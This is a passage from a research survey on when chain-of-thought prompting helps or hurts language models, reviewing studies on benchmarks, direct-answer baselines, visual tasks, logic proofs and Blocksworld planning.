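"Soft reasoning" means questions in everyday language that take more than a simple inference, such as who committed the murder in a short mystery. The average for mathematics combines widely differing results, including those from GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions on which every model scored between 18 and 29 percent with either prompt. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the lack of a gain there shows only that the questions were too hard for these models under the test conditions.

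Much of the gain on knowledge questions, an apparent exception to the pattern, comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and from a harder version, MMLU Pro. To explain this gain, Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95 percent of the total gain on MMLU.

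A small overall gain can come almost entirely from one type of question. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, 100 of which involve an equals sign. With chain-of-thought, a model gets 38 more of those 100 right and 2 more of the other 900. Its overall score rises by 4 points, about as much as GPT-4o gained on MMLU, but 38 of the 40 extra correct answers come from a tenth of the exam. Someone who saw only the overall gain might conclude that chain-of-thought helps a little with history and law, when it helps a lot with calculation and hardly at all with anything else.

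The equals sign is only a rough marker of mathematics, and a user can't always check for it before choosing a prompt, because it may appear only in the reply. But it separates the questions well enough to show that whether a question needs calculation matters more than the subject of the exam. Business questions, for example, often gained from step-by-step prompts because they involved sums of money.

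Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it has a natural, agreed-upon translation into a formal system such as arithmetic, logic or a planning language. Their example of a non-symbolic problem is where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. By this definition, planning problems and logic puzzles are symbolic and should gain from chain-of-thought. In a separate experiment, they found that the gain on symbolic problems comes mainly from carrying out steps rather than deciding which steps to take. Deciding on the steps is usually the harder part of a planning problem.

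The study can't settle whether chain-of-thought helps with planning, because only one of its 20 datasets, BiGGen Bench, contains planning tasks, and there another model grades free-form replies instead of checking whether a plan works. Chain-of-thought also used far more computation than direct answering in these comparisons. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's answer began at about the 28th character of its reply with the direct prompt and at about the 1,035th with chain-of-thought. Sprague and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would use the same amount of computation for both, for example by combining the direct answers to several prompts. Some of the models may also have seen the test questions during training, and a weak direct baseline would make any gain from chain-of-thought look larger.

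### Rules that are hard to put into words

An average gain near zero can hide tasks on which written reasoning lowers performance. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such tasks in psychology, which has long documented cases in which people do worse when they think aloud. They expected a model to do worse too if the cause was something people and models share, such as the limits of language, but not if it was particular to people, such as a small working memory.

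Liu and colleagues first tested models on learning an artificial grammar, a small diagram of points connected by arrows. Each arrow carries a letter, and any route through the diagram spells a valid "word". People who have seen enough of these words can often recognize new ones without being able to say how, and in some studies they did worse when told to look for a rule. Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars and 4,400 test words. For each test word, the model saw 15 valid examples and had to say whether the new word fit the same grammar. Half of the test words did, and the rest had one letter wrong, so guessing would score 50 percent.

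| Model | Direct answer (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | −23.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 | −8.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 61.95 | −6.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | +1.8 |

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7 percent on a sample of 440 of these problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0 percent on the same sample with direct answers. This 36.3-point gap is the largest in the study, but other differences between the two models may account for part of it. GPT-4o's own 23.1-point drop is better evidence because only the prompt changed.

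These results need not conflict with the theory of written steps. A transformer can follow any finite-state grammar it knows by writing down one state per letter, but here it has to infer the grammar from 15 words. If it writes down a wrong rule and applies it carefully, it will reject valid words that it might have accepted for their general resemblance to the examples.

Chain-of-thought also hurt performance on the other two tasks where Liu and colleagues expected it to. In one, the model saw a face and had to find the same person among five candidates who all fitted the same verbal description. All six vision models they tested did worse with chain-of-thought, perhaps because words such as "brown hair" can't capture the differences between similar faces. In the other, the model had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions. An explanation in words favors the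 simple rule, which fails on every exception, and models took up to 331 percent more rounds to learn the labels with chain-of-thought.

Liu and colleagues expected chain-of-thought to do no harm on three more tasks, because people's difficulty with them had a cause that models don't share. They first reported that it did no harm, but their 2025 conference version describes a mix of gains and losses on these tasks. Comparing models with people therefore helps to find tasks where chain-of-thought may do harm, but it doesn't reliably predict where it won't. One of the three was a logic task on which models did no better than chance without reasoning, so chain-of-thought had little room to lower their scores. All the models date from 2024.

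Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, studied the same difficulty on a larger scale. They tested 16 models on nine sets of problems in which a few examples illustrate an unstated rule. If the list 4, 7, 9 becomes 9 and the list 2, 5 becomes 5, the rule might be "keep the last number" or "keep the largest". Other sets use colored grids or commands in an invented language. None of the examples included reasoning. Direct answering beat chain-of-thought by an average of 5.1 points, or about 20 percent in relative terms, which implies scores of roughly 30 percent for direct answering and 25 percent for chain-of-thought. Tree-of-thought, the search method that helped with the Game of 24, trailed direct answering by 9.6 points. On the two sets where they could vary the number of examples, direct answering's lead over chain-of-thought grew as they added more.

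Zheng and colleagues then tested several explanations. One was that the reasoning puts too much text between the examples and the answer. To isolate this effect, they had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down to one before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. They also moved the model's own reasoning before the examples, so that the answer again directly followed the examples. This recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy. On two of the datasets, models did better after reciting irrelevant text than after reasoning, so some of the harm must come from what the reasoning contains.

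The rest of the explanation is that models were worse at finding a rule than at applying one. On MiniSCAN, which uses an invented language, they found the rule and applied it correctly on only 5.3 percent of problems, but chain-of-thought prompting gave the right answer on 16.7 percent. Many correct answers therefore came after the model had stated the rule incorrectly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model can still pick up the pattern from the examples without stating it, as it does when answering directly, and that a wrong explanation interferes with this.

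Reasoning models did not clearly avoid the problem. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. On three of the datasets, R1 averaged 26.8 percent and V3, answering directly, averaged 26.5 percent, although R1 used about 13 times as many tokens by the paper's measure. R1 was 6.5 points ahead on a set of visual patterns written as text and 6.8 points behind on translating sentences into a formal language. QwQ-32B and OpenAI's o1-mini did worse than either. These were the reasoning models available in early 2025, and later ones may be better at proposing a rule and checking it against every example.

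### Reasoning about pictures

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought on 12 kinds of image task, using 14 models without reasoning training. Chain-of-thought lowered the average score by 4.8 points on counting objects, 4.6 on locating an object in the picture and 3.3 on questions that combine a picture with outside knowledge. It raised the average score by 6.1 points on mathematics, 4.9 on questions about several images and 2.9 on science. On logical and algorithmic problems, it tended to help larger models and often hurt smaller ones.

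The researchers looked for the cause in long chains of thought. They divided each chain into ten equal parts and used GPT-4.1 to mark where the model reconsidered its reasoning or looked at the image again. Models reconsidered their reasoning most often in the middle of the chain, but they referred back to the image less and less as the chain went on. Measurements inside the models also showed attention shifting from the image to the model's own text. If a model miscounts at the start, it may then reason carefully from the wrong number.

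This explanation fits the results but rests on a correlation. There is more direct evidence that the models' main weakness is visual perception. When the researchers split problems into smaller questions, models scored about 20 points lower on questions that required the picture than on questions they could answer from the text alone. In the logical problems, over 80 percent of the errors in the chains of thought came from faulty reasoning about the picture. A model that has to plan moves from a photograph of blocks could therefore fail by misreading the photograph before it starts to plan.

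Reasoning training improved five openly available models only slightly, possibly because it had concentrated on mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking improved more on its predecessor, with gains across the reasoning tasks, including 24.7 points on the algorithmic ones. The 2026 paper tests only models from 2025 or earlier, so it can't show whether the newest ones still lose accuracy on counting.

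### Long proofs

In all these cases, the model lacks a clear statement of the rules or has to work from an image. Logic problems state their rules clearly in text, but one large experiment still found that written steps could harm performance. For *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built a collection of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which joins simple true-or-false claims with words such as "and", "or" and "implies". Each statement comes with a computer-checkable proof that it is true or false.

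The experiment used two trained versions of each model. The direct version learned to read a statement and reply "true" or "false". The trace version learned to write the whole proof first, including any dead ends. Both trained only on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median, and were tested on statements with longer proofs. The models came from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, in various sizes.

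The result depended on a task's breadth, which the authors define as the number of different statements of a given size, and its depth, the number of steps in a proof. Traces usually helped in the two broad, shallow collections, especially with larger models, while direct answers did better in the two narrow ones. The deepest collection used the pigeonhole principle, which is that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two pigeons. The principle is obvious to people, but a proof in this kind of logic can be extremely long. In this collection, the direct version of a 7-billion-parameter model beat the trace version by as much as 50 points.

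The trace models made fewer errors in which they called a true statement false or a false one true. They lost on deep statements mainly because they often kept writing and never reached an answer. A model trained only on short proofs may not have learned how to finish a long one.

Tong and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in a much simpler setting. They arranged symbols in B separate chains of D symbols each and trained one-layer transformers to determine whether one symbol leads to another. The direct model received only the two symbols, while the trace model first listed the other symbols in the second symbol's chain. They trained both models on pairs that were close together and tested them on pairs farther apart.

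As the number of chains grew, the direct model's test accuracy fell roughly as the inverse square of that number, while the trace model's stayed level. As the chains got longer, the direct model had the advantage. The longest chain it could learn was roughly proportional to its width H (the number of values it uses to represent each token), while the trace model's limit was roughly proportional to √H. Doubling the width therefore roughly doubled the manageable length for the direct model but increased it by only about 41 percent for the trace model. The paper's explanation is that in a long list, the one symbol that matters makes up a smaller share of the text the model has to take into account.

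They don't claim that dilution explains the failures of the large models, whose more obvious problem was endless proofs. The direct models only had to answer "true" or "false", so they could also score well by learning a shortcut that works for a narrow family of statements. That would be harder on most planning problems, because such a shortcut is unlikely to produce a valid plan of a dozen moves.

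*Boule or Baguette?* (2026), the research team's summary for its Kempner Institute, makes the broader claim that direct models can outperform "reasoning models" by up to 50 points on tasks with long chains of steps. Those reasoning models had learned to copy one fixed style of proof, whereas reinforcement learning leaves models such as DeepSeek-R1 free to take a shorter route if one works. The experiment shows that long traces can fail even when the rules are clear, but the 50-point figure doesn't apply to DeepSeek-R1 and similar models.

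### Longer traces in newer models

Newer reasoning models can also write too much. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), their accuracy often rises with the length of the trace and then falls. On trivial problems, they may write tens or even hundreds of times as much as a model without reasoning training and gain very little. Some keep reasoning even when told to answer directly. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites findings that the best trace length gets shorter as models become more capable, and that wrong answers used 225 percent more tokens than right ones on difficult benchmarks. The wrong answers may have been longer only because the questions were harder.

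A better test is to limit the length of the reasoning and check whether accuracy improves. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes such a test with questions about what other people believe or intend. Models tended to fail these questions when they reasoned at length, and capping the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem. The paper attributes the failures partly to models using the answer options to justify a choice instead of working out an answer first.

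The effect also varies within a single subject. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions tried on models including Claude Opus 4.6, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer after further thought. These results show that written reasoning could still lower accuracy in 2026, but not that the large drops of 2024 persist in the strongest models.

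### What averages leave out about planning and puzzles

A few of the datasets in Sprague and colleagues' study resemble the puzzles in this report. The closest to the seating puzzle is the set of "logic games" from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, which ask test takers to put people in order or divide them into groups under a list of rules. Across the 14 models, the average score was about 26 percent with direct answers and 28 percent with chain-of-thought, a much smaller gain than the average for symbolic tasks. Guessing among the five options would give 20 percent, and the best model reached only 38 percent. The models of 2024 were bad at these questions, and a stronger model might gain much more from chain-of-thought.

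In another dataset, models read a story about people's skills and how well they work together, then divide them among jobs. Chain-of-thought helped Gemini 1.5 Flash only when the prompt included an example. Without one, the model scored 55.2 percent with direct answers and 48.8 percent with chain-of-thought. With one example, it scored 54.4 percent with direct answers and 90.0 percent with chain-of-thought. Llama 3.1 70B improved in a similar way, but Qwen 2 72B still did about 10 points worse with chain-of-thought. Sprague and colleagues think that the last step, choosing the best division, was hard to follow from the instructions alone and much clearer in the worked example. If so, scores without the example depended on understanding the procedure as well as carrying it out.

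Such cases make it hard to generalize from a gain on a benchmark. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, reviewed more than 300 papers and similarly concluded that an improvement may come from the prompt or the structure of a particular benchmark rather than from better general reasoning.

An average also mixes easy and hard problems. Suppose a model solves 95 percent of three-person seating puzzles directly and 98 percent with chain-of-thought. With six people, the figures are 40 and 85 percent, and with fifteen people they are 1 and 4 percent. The gains are 3, 45 and 3 points, and their average, 17, matches none of them. A method that adds 17 points at every size would have the same average. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to vary the problem size while keeping the rules the same.

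A direct answer to a multiple-choice question can also be right by luck or because the other options look wrong. A plan has to work from the first move to the last, so its score depends much more on whether the model can carry out the whole procedure. CoT could therefore help more with plans than with multiple-choice questions, or both methods could score near zero on plans.

Some of the negative results apply to planning and puzzles more than others. In the grammar and pattern tasks, a model goes wrong because it has to guess the rule, whereas a seating puzzle or a Blocksworld problem states its rules. The losses on image tasks are relevant only to puzzles presented as pictures. The logic experiment is closer to planning, because its rules are explicit and its solutions can be very long. A planner that writes out every state of a long search could likewise never reach its answer.

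## How much reasoning a direct answer already contains

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends on the direct answer as much as on the chain of thought. If a model already works through the problem in its "direct" reply, a step-by-step prompt adds little, so the gain looks small even though the written reasoning helped.

### Three prompts for the same science questions

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The "direct" prompt told the model to give only the answer, without explanation or thinking. The "step by step" prompt told it to think step by step. The "default" prompt was the question alone, without the answer format the other two required. Because a model's answer to the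 same question can vary, the researchers asked each question 25 times with each prompt.

For the five models without reasoning training, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy over the direct prompt by 4.4 percent (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) to 13.5 percent (Gemini 2.0 Flash). It also added 5 to 15 seconds to response times, an increase of 35 to 600 percent. But the share of questions that a model got right on all 25 tries rose clearly only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That share hardly changed for GPT-4o and fell for the other three models, including a 17.2 percent drop for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

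Step-by-step prompting can raise average accuracy while lowering consistency. Suppose a model that answers directly gets an easy question right 25 times out of 25 and a hard one 5 times out of 25. With step-by-step prompting, it gets them right 24 and 15 times. Its average accuracy rises from 60 to 78 percent, but it no longer answers either question correctly every time. Someone who needs a correct answer on every run might prefer the direct prompt for easy questions.

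Most models wrote a short chain of thought even with the default prompt. Comparing step-by-step replies with default replies therefore mostly compares two kinds of written reasoning. The direct prompt suppresses reasoning that the model would normally do.

The other three were reasoning models. The step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 2.9 percent for o3-mini and 3.1 percent for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made replies take 20 to 80 percent longer. These models reason before answering with either prompt, so the figures measure only the effect of the extra instruction. The "decreasing value" in the report's title refers to the prompt, whose value can fall even if reasoning remains as useful as before.

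### Asking for an answer and forcing one

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering. In 16 of them, the model could still write out its reasoning, because the researchers only asked for the final answer, showed examples with bare answers or posed the question alone. Ariel and colleagues call a direct answer of this kind the requested baseline. For a forced baseline, the evaluator writes the beginning of the answer into the model's reply and cuts the model off after a few words.

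They compared both baselines with chain-of-thought on 29 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with up to 35 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). Every prompt asked for the final answer in a box, and the chain-of-thought prompt added "Let's think step by step". In the forced condition, the researchers wrote the start of the box themselves and let the model generate at most 16 more tokens. They repeated everything with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates that varied in wording and layout, and averaged the results.

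One MATH-500 question asks, in effect, what number to multiply 10 by to get the same result as dividing it by 2/3. When asked for only the answer, a Qwen model explained in 84 tokens that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and correctly answered 3/2. With chain-of-thought, it reached the same answer in 218 tokens. When forced to give only the answer, it wrote "10 × 3/2", which contains the right fraction but doesn't answer the question.

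Ariel and colleagues count a requested answer as long if it has more than 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. On average, 43 percent of requested answers were long on each of the two mathematics sets and 32 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. The share varied widely between models, ranging from 0 to 100 percent on GSM8K.

A long answer may restate the question without any reasoning, so the researchers had another language model check 2,525 requested answers for at least one step that wasn't already in the question. It found such a step in 68 percent of the long answers on MATH-500, 63 percent on GSM8K and 44 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, but in no more than 1 percent of the short ones. Two people who read a sample agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other.

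The wording of the request greatly affected answer length. With no instruction about showing working, practically every GSM8K answer was long. With an instruction not to show any working "under any circumstances", a third were still long. Across six versions of the request, average forced accuracy stayed between 22.8 and 25.1 percent, while requested accuracy rose and fell with the share of long answers.

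Examples suppressed the reasoning far better than instructions did. When the prompt included five example questions with answers but no reasoning, the share of long replies on GSM8K dropped from 43.7 to 4.0 percent. This suggests that hidden reasoning distorted comparisons like the one in Wei et al. (2022), which used eight such examples in its direct prompts, less than it distorted later comparisons without examples.

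### Correcting for the long answers

On MATH-500, long requested answers scored closer to chain-of-thought answers than to forced ones. They were correct 38.0 percent of the time, compared with 46.9 percent for chain-of-thought answers and 17.7 percent for forced answers on the same questions. Where requested answers were short, they were correct 24.3 percent of the time, close to the 27.9 percent for forced answers.

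This leads to a simple correction. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, F its forced accuracy, R its requested accuracy and w its share of long requested answers. If long answers score like chain-of-thought and short ones like forced answers, then

R ≈ wC + (1 − w)F

Subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R ≈ (1 − w)(C − F)

So the gain over requested answers should be the gain over forced answers multiplied by the share of short replies.

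The most striking case is Alibaba's commercial model Qwen4-Max, which the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. On the 398 MATH-500 questions with numerical answers, it gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced ones. Since 79 percent of its requested answers were long and 21 percent were short, the correction gives 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Most of the difference between the two gains therefore came from reasoning that the model wrote when asked not to.

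They also tested Qwen4-Max on 100 questions from each set:

| Questions | Long requested answers (%) | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 76 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39 | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |

The correction is only approximate. The median open-weight model's long requested answers closed about half of the gap between forced and chain-of-thought accuracy on MATH-500, whereas the formula assumes they close all of it. Models also wrote long answers more often on harder questions, where reasoning may matter more than average.

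### Which of two models gains more

Models differ in how often they reason in their requested answers, so using those answers as the baseline instead of forced ones can shrink the gains from chain-of-thought and also change which model appears to benefit most. Suppose model A scores 40 percent with forced answers, 70 with requested ones and 90 with chain-of-thought. Model B never reasons unless told to and scores 50, 50 and 85. A gains 50 points over forced answers and B gains 35, but over requested answers A gains only 20 while B still gains 35.

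Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models and found that switching baselines changed which model gained more in 20 percent of pairs on GSM8K, 21 percent on MATH-500 and 18 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. Switching prompt templates under the same baseline changed the order in only 4 to 8 percent. Even among the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, 50 changed order.

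The correction removed many of the reversals in mathematics. On MATH-500, the gain over forced answers ordered 84 of the 406 pairs differently from the gain over requested answers, while the corrected gain ordered only 24 differently. On GSM8K, the number fell from 83 to 48.

The choice of baseline also affects the common claim that chain-of-thought helps larger models more. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven of eight series of differently sized models when the baseline was requested answers, but in only four when it was forced answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series with requested answers and all eight with forced ones. The gap between kinds of task was much more consistent. In BIG-Bench Hard, chain-of-thought improved symbolic tasks by 14.5 points more than language tasks when compared with requested answers, and by 18.2 points more when compared with forced ones, so the pattern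 in Sprague and colleagues' survey doesn't depend on the choice of baseline.

For six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, the result also depended on the baseline in 9 of 45 comparisons over the three sets of questions. Size didn't predict how often a model reasoned unprompted. On GSM8K, 41 percent of the requested answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model were long, compared with almost none from the largest Mistral model.

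These reversals can mislead anyone who uses published gains to choose models. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that can use chain-of-thought for only a third of its models and prompts the rest for a bare answer. On MATH-500, choosing that third by gains over forced answers gained 13.1 fewer points per chosen model than choosing by gains over requested answers. The best possible choice would have gained 56.0 points. In mathematics, counting long answers on as few as 50 questions was enough to estimate the correction reliably, and the correction removed most of this loss.

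### When length does not reveal reasoning

The researchers held back a fourth set, HotpotQA, until they had finished their other analyses. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Switching baselines again reversed 21 percent of the pairs, and the correction did not help. Chain-of-thought added a median of only 0.7 points, so small differences could change the order. Many correct answers were also long names. Only 20 percent of answers over 16 tokens contained reasoning, and raising the limit to 64 tokens missed most of the answers that did.

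Plans should cause the same trouble. A bare list of twelve Blocksworld moves is longer than 16 tokens, so its length wouldn't show whether the model had reasoned first. A forced baseline for planning would need a much higher limit, and a model might use the extra tokens to reason. Looking for text before the first move makes more sense than counting tokens.

### Does forcing an answer distort it?

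Accuracy on forced answers might be low partly because the setup is unusual, and not only because the model can't write out its reasoning. Models normally begin their own replies, and few users cut them off after 16 tokens. The short answers that models wrote themselves on request provide a check. In the median open-weight model, these scored 0.1 points below forced answers to the same questions on MATH-500 and 3.4 points below on GSM8K, so forcing did little to lower a typical model's accuracy.

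For some models, the method of getting a direct answer made a big difference. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reasoned in only 4 percent of its requested answers on MATH-500, but it scored 36.2 percent when asked for the answer and 50.7 percent when the researchers forced one by beginning the reply. The reason for this gain remains unclear. The general pattern held without this model, as switching baselines still reversed 69 of the remaining 378 pairs.

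Forcing an answer can also disrupt its format. On BIG-Bench Hard, a recent DeepSeek model scored 19.8 percent with forced answers when only the prescribed format counted as correct, and 65.8 percent when right answers in other forms also counted. The model often put the option's text in the box where a letter was required, or added extra formatting around the letter. An evaluator who saw only the lower score could mistake this 46-point formatting loss for a lack of reasoning ability.

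Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning. Requested answers show what a user will get from a given instruction, including any reasoning the model adds. Forced answers are a closer measure of what the model can do without written steps, provided the scoring handles odd formats. They recommend that researchers report how they obtained the direct answers and how many were long.

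### Models that always reason

According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now reason by default, and users can no longer switch the reasoning off. An evaluator can still ask for only an answer or, if the interface allows it, write the first words of the reply. But a short visible answer may follow a long hidden trace, so counting the words in the reply would miss that reasoning.

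Even a switch doesn't guarantee a direct answer, as Qwen4-Max shows. Decision models, a recent type, by contrast give direct answers by design, because they score a fixed list of options in one pass and return no text. They can choose only among the options they receive, so they could pick the best of five plans but couldn't write a new one.

### Changing the model's starting state

Forced accuracy measures how a model performs from one starting point. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, asked whether the same model could do better from another. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, including 23 from BIG-Bench Hard. A few closely resemble the puzzles discussed earlier. "Logical deduction" requires ordering several objects from a list of clues, and "shuffled objects" requires working out who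 holds what after a series of swaps. With a direct prompt, the models wrote about one token per answer, so they produced these scores with almost no written reasoning.

| Task | Guessing (%) | Llama, direct (%) | Llama, CoT (%) | Qwen, direct (%) | Qwen, CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, 3 objects | 33 | 51 | 74 | 76 | 88 |
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 20 | 37 | 51 | 54 | 65 |
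| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 14 | 30 | 42 | 50 | 52 |
| Shuffled objects, 3 objects | 33 | 33 | 63 | 27 | 82 |
| Shuffled objects, 5 objects | 20 | 16 | 58 | 19 | 84 |
| Shuffled objects, 7 objects | 14 | 16 | 45 | 13 | 74 |

Direct answers were no better than guessing on the swaps, where each step changes the result of the one before, but they were well above chance on the ordering puzzles. A multiple-choice question about one position may not require working out the whole order, as in the faulty seating puzzle where Dee sat in chair 1 either way.

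The researchers then had the model write a chain of thought and saved its hidden state (the list of numbers that represents the text at one layer and position) at every token in the chain. Next they gave the model the direct prompt, replaced the last hidden state of that prompt with a saved one, and checked whether the answer was now correct. For Llama, about 17 percent of the saved states produced a correct answer.

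For each question, they averaged the states that worked (c⁺) and those that failed (c⁻) and combined the two averages into a direction:

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

Finally, they ran the direct prompt again and, before the model wrote anything, rotated the prompt's last hidden state once to point along d, keeping its length the same. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46 to 85 percent, compared with 69 percent for chain-of-thought. Qwen's rose from 52 to 86 percent, compared with 77 percent. Both models wrote an average of 19 tokens, about a tenth as many as with chain-of-thought.

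The comparison with chain-of-thought is unfair because the method needs each question's own chain of thought and correct answer. The researchers used the answer to sort the saved states into those that worked and those that failed. When they averaged the directions for a whole task, Llama's accuracy went back to 46 percent, even on the questions included in the average. Using a program to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone didn't improve accuracy either.

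The direction may also carry the answer itself. On a true-or-false question whose answer is "true", every state that works makes the model write "true", so the average of those states could point toward that word. Rotating the state toward the average of the failed states instead lowered Llama's accuracy to 9 percent, far below what guessing would achieve on many of the tasks, as one would expect if the states favored particular answers.

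On arithmetic, the direction seems to prompt some written working as well as an answer. Llama's replies on GSM8K averaged 39 tokens and included short calculations such as "$21 + $50 = $71". Ariel and colleagues would class replies of that length as long, so the 85 percent doesn't measure only what the model can do without writing out steps. The experiment still suggests that small models can often reach the right answer with much less writing than usual if something puts them in the right state. Nobody has yet found a way to identify that state for a new question.

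### What current models can do without writing

Larger and newer models can do much more in a direct answer. When forced to answer within 16 tokens, Qwen4-Max solved 90.2 percent of a sample of 100 GSM8K questions and 83.9 percent of a sample of 100 from MATH-500. The median open-weight model solved 25.9 percent of the full GSM8K set and 22.3 percent of the full MATH-500 set. Both benchmarks have been public for years, so the models may have memorized some of the answers, but a model from 2022 would have needed a chain of thought to approach such scores.

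Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares this ability across subjects by how long the tasks take people. The study covers 43 benchmarks and models as recent as GPT-5.5. A model that solves half of the problems that typically take people three minutes has a 50 percent time horizon of three minutes. Human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty for a model, because recalling facts and tracking swaps might each take a person three minutes but require very different numbers of dependent steps.

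Better general text prediction also seems to improve direct answers. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, reports that lower perplexity in the base model, before it learns to act as an assistant, improves reasoning without a chain of thought. Some changes to the model's architecture do so too. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post that collects evidence on the same relationship, also describes a strong correlation between the two.

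If this trend continues, chain-of-thought should help less on small puzzles, because models will solve more of them directly. Long puzzles still run into the limit on sequential operations. A looped transformer eases this limit by sending the text through the same layers several times before it produces a token, and draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way. Ten passes through 50 layers would allow about as many sequential operations as one pass through 500 layers. But with any fixed number of passes, a long enough series of swaps would still require written steps.

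## Planning experiments that change only the prompt

Planning tasks suit experiments on prompts because software can generate as many new problems as a study needs and check every plan a model writes. Researchers can keep the model, the problems and the checker the same, change the prompt, and count how many plans work.

### GPT-4 on Blocksworld in 2023

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The prompt described the actions and rules in ordinary English, showed one solved problem with its plan, and posed a new problem. GPT-4 solved 206 problems (34.3 percent) with this prompt and 210 without the example. Of 50 human volunteers given one problem each, 39 (78 percent) solved it.

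In the chain-of-thought version, the example gave the state before each action, the reason the action was legal, and the state afterwards. GPT-4 had to annotate its own plan in the same way. It solved 214 problems, eight more than with the plain example, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Illegal moves explain only some of GPT-4's failures. Valmeekam and colleagues rechecked its plans under lenient rules, in which every move is always legal and no fact ever stops being true. About 39 percent of the plans still failed. Under those rules, a plan fails only if part of the goal is false at the start and no move in the plan makes it true. These plans therefore lacked a necessary move, and listing the state after each step doesn't supply the missing move.

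The researchers then changed the names in the problems but kept the rules the same. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and "on the table" became "planet". A classical planner solves the renamed problems exactly as before, but GPT-4 solved only 26 of 600, or 4.3 percent. With random strings as names, it solved 12. With the first set of names, the state-tracking prompt raised the number solved from 26 to 54, or 9 percent. A doubling on 600 problems is unlikely to be chance, though Valmeekam and colleagues don't count it as a significant improvement. Writing out the state may help more when the names give no hint of what an action does.

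Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 relied on familiar patterns instead of reasoning from the rules, but its scores are now out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports newer models' results on four sets of problems, including the disguised Blocksworld, from PlanBench, a benchmark by Valmeekam's group. Without help from a planner, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 percent and GPT-5-mini 76.6 percent.

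### From a general instruction to a stacking recipe

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, asked how closely a demonstration has to match a problem before it helps. They used five chain-of-thought prompts, from the most general to the narrowest:

- The universal prompt adds only "let's think step by step".
- The progression proof suits any problem in PDDL. Its examples give the state before and after each action and the reason the action is legal.
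- The Blocksworld algorithm suits any Blocksworld problem. Its examples follow the rule of putting every block on the table before building the goal stack.
- The stacking recipe suits only table-to-stack problems, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack.
- The alphabetical recipe suits only table-to-stack problems whose goal follows the alphabet: A, then B, then C.

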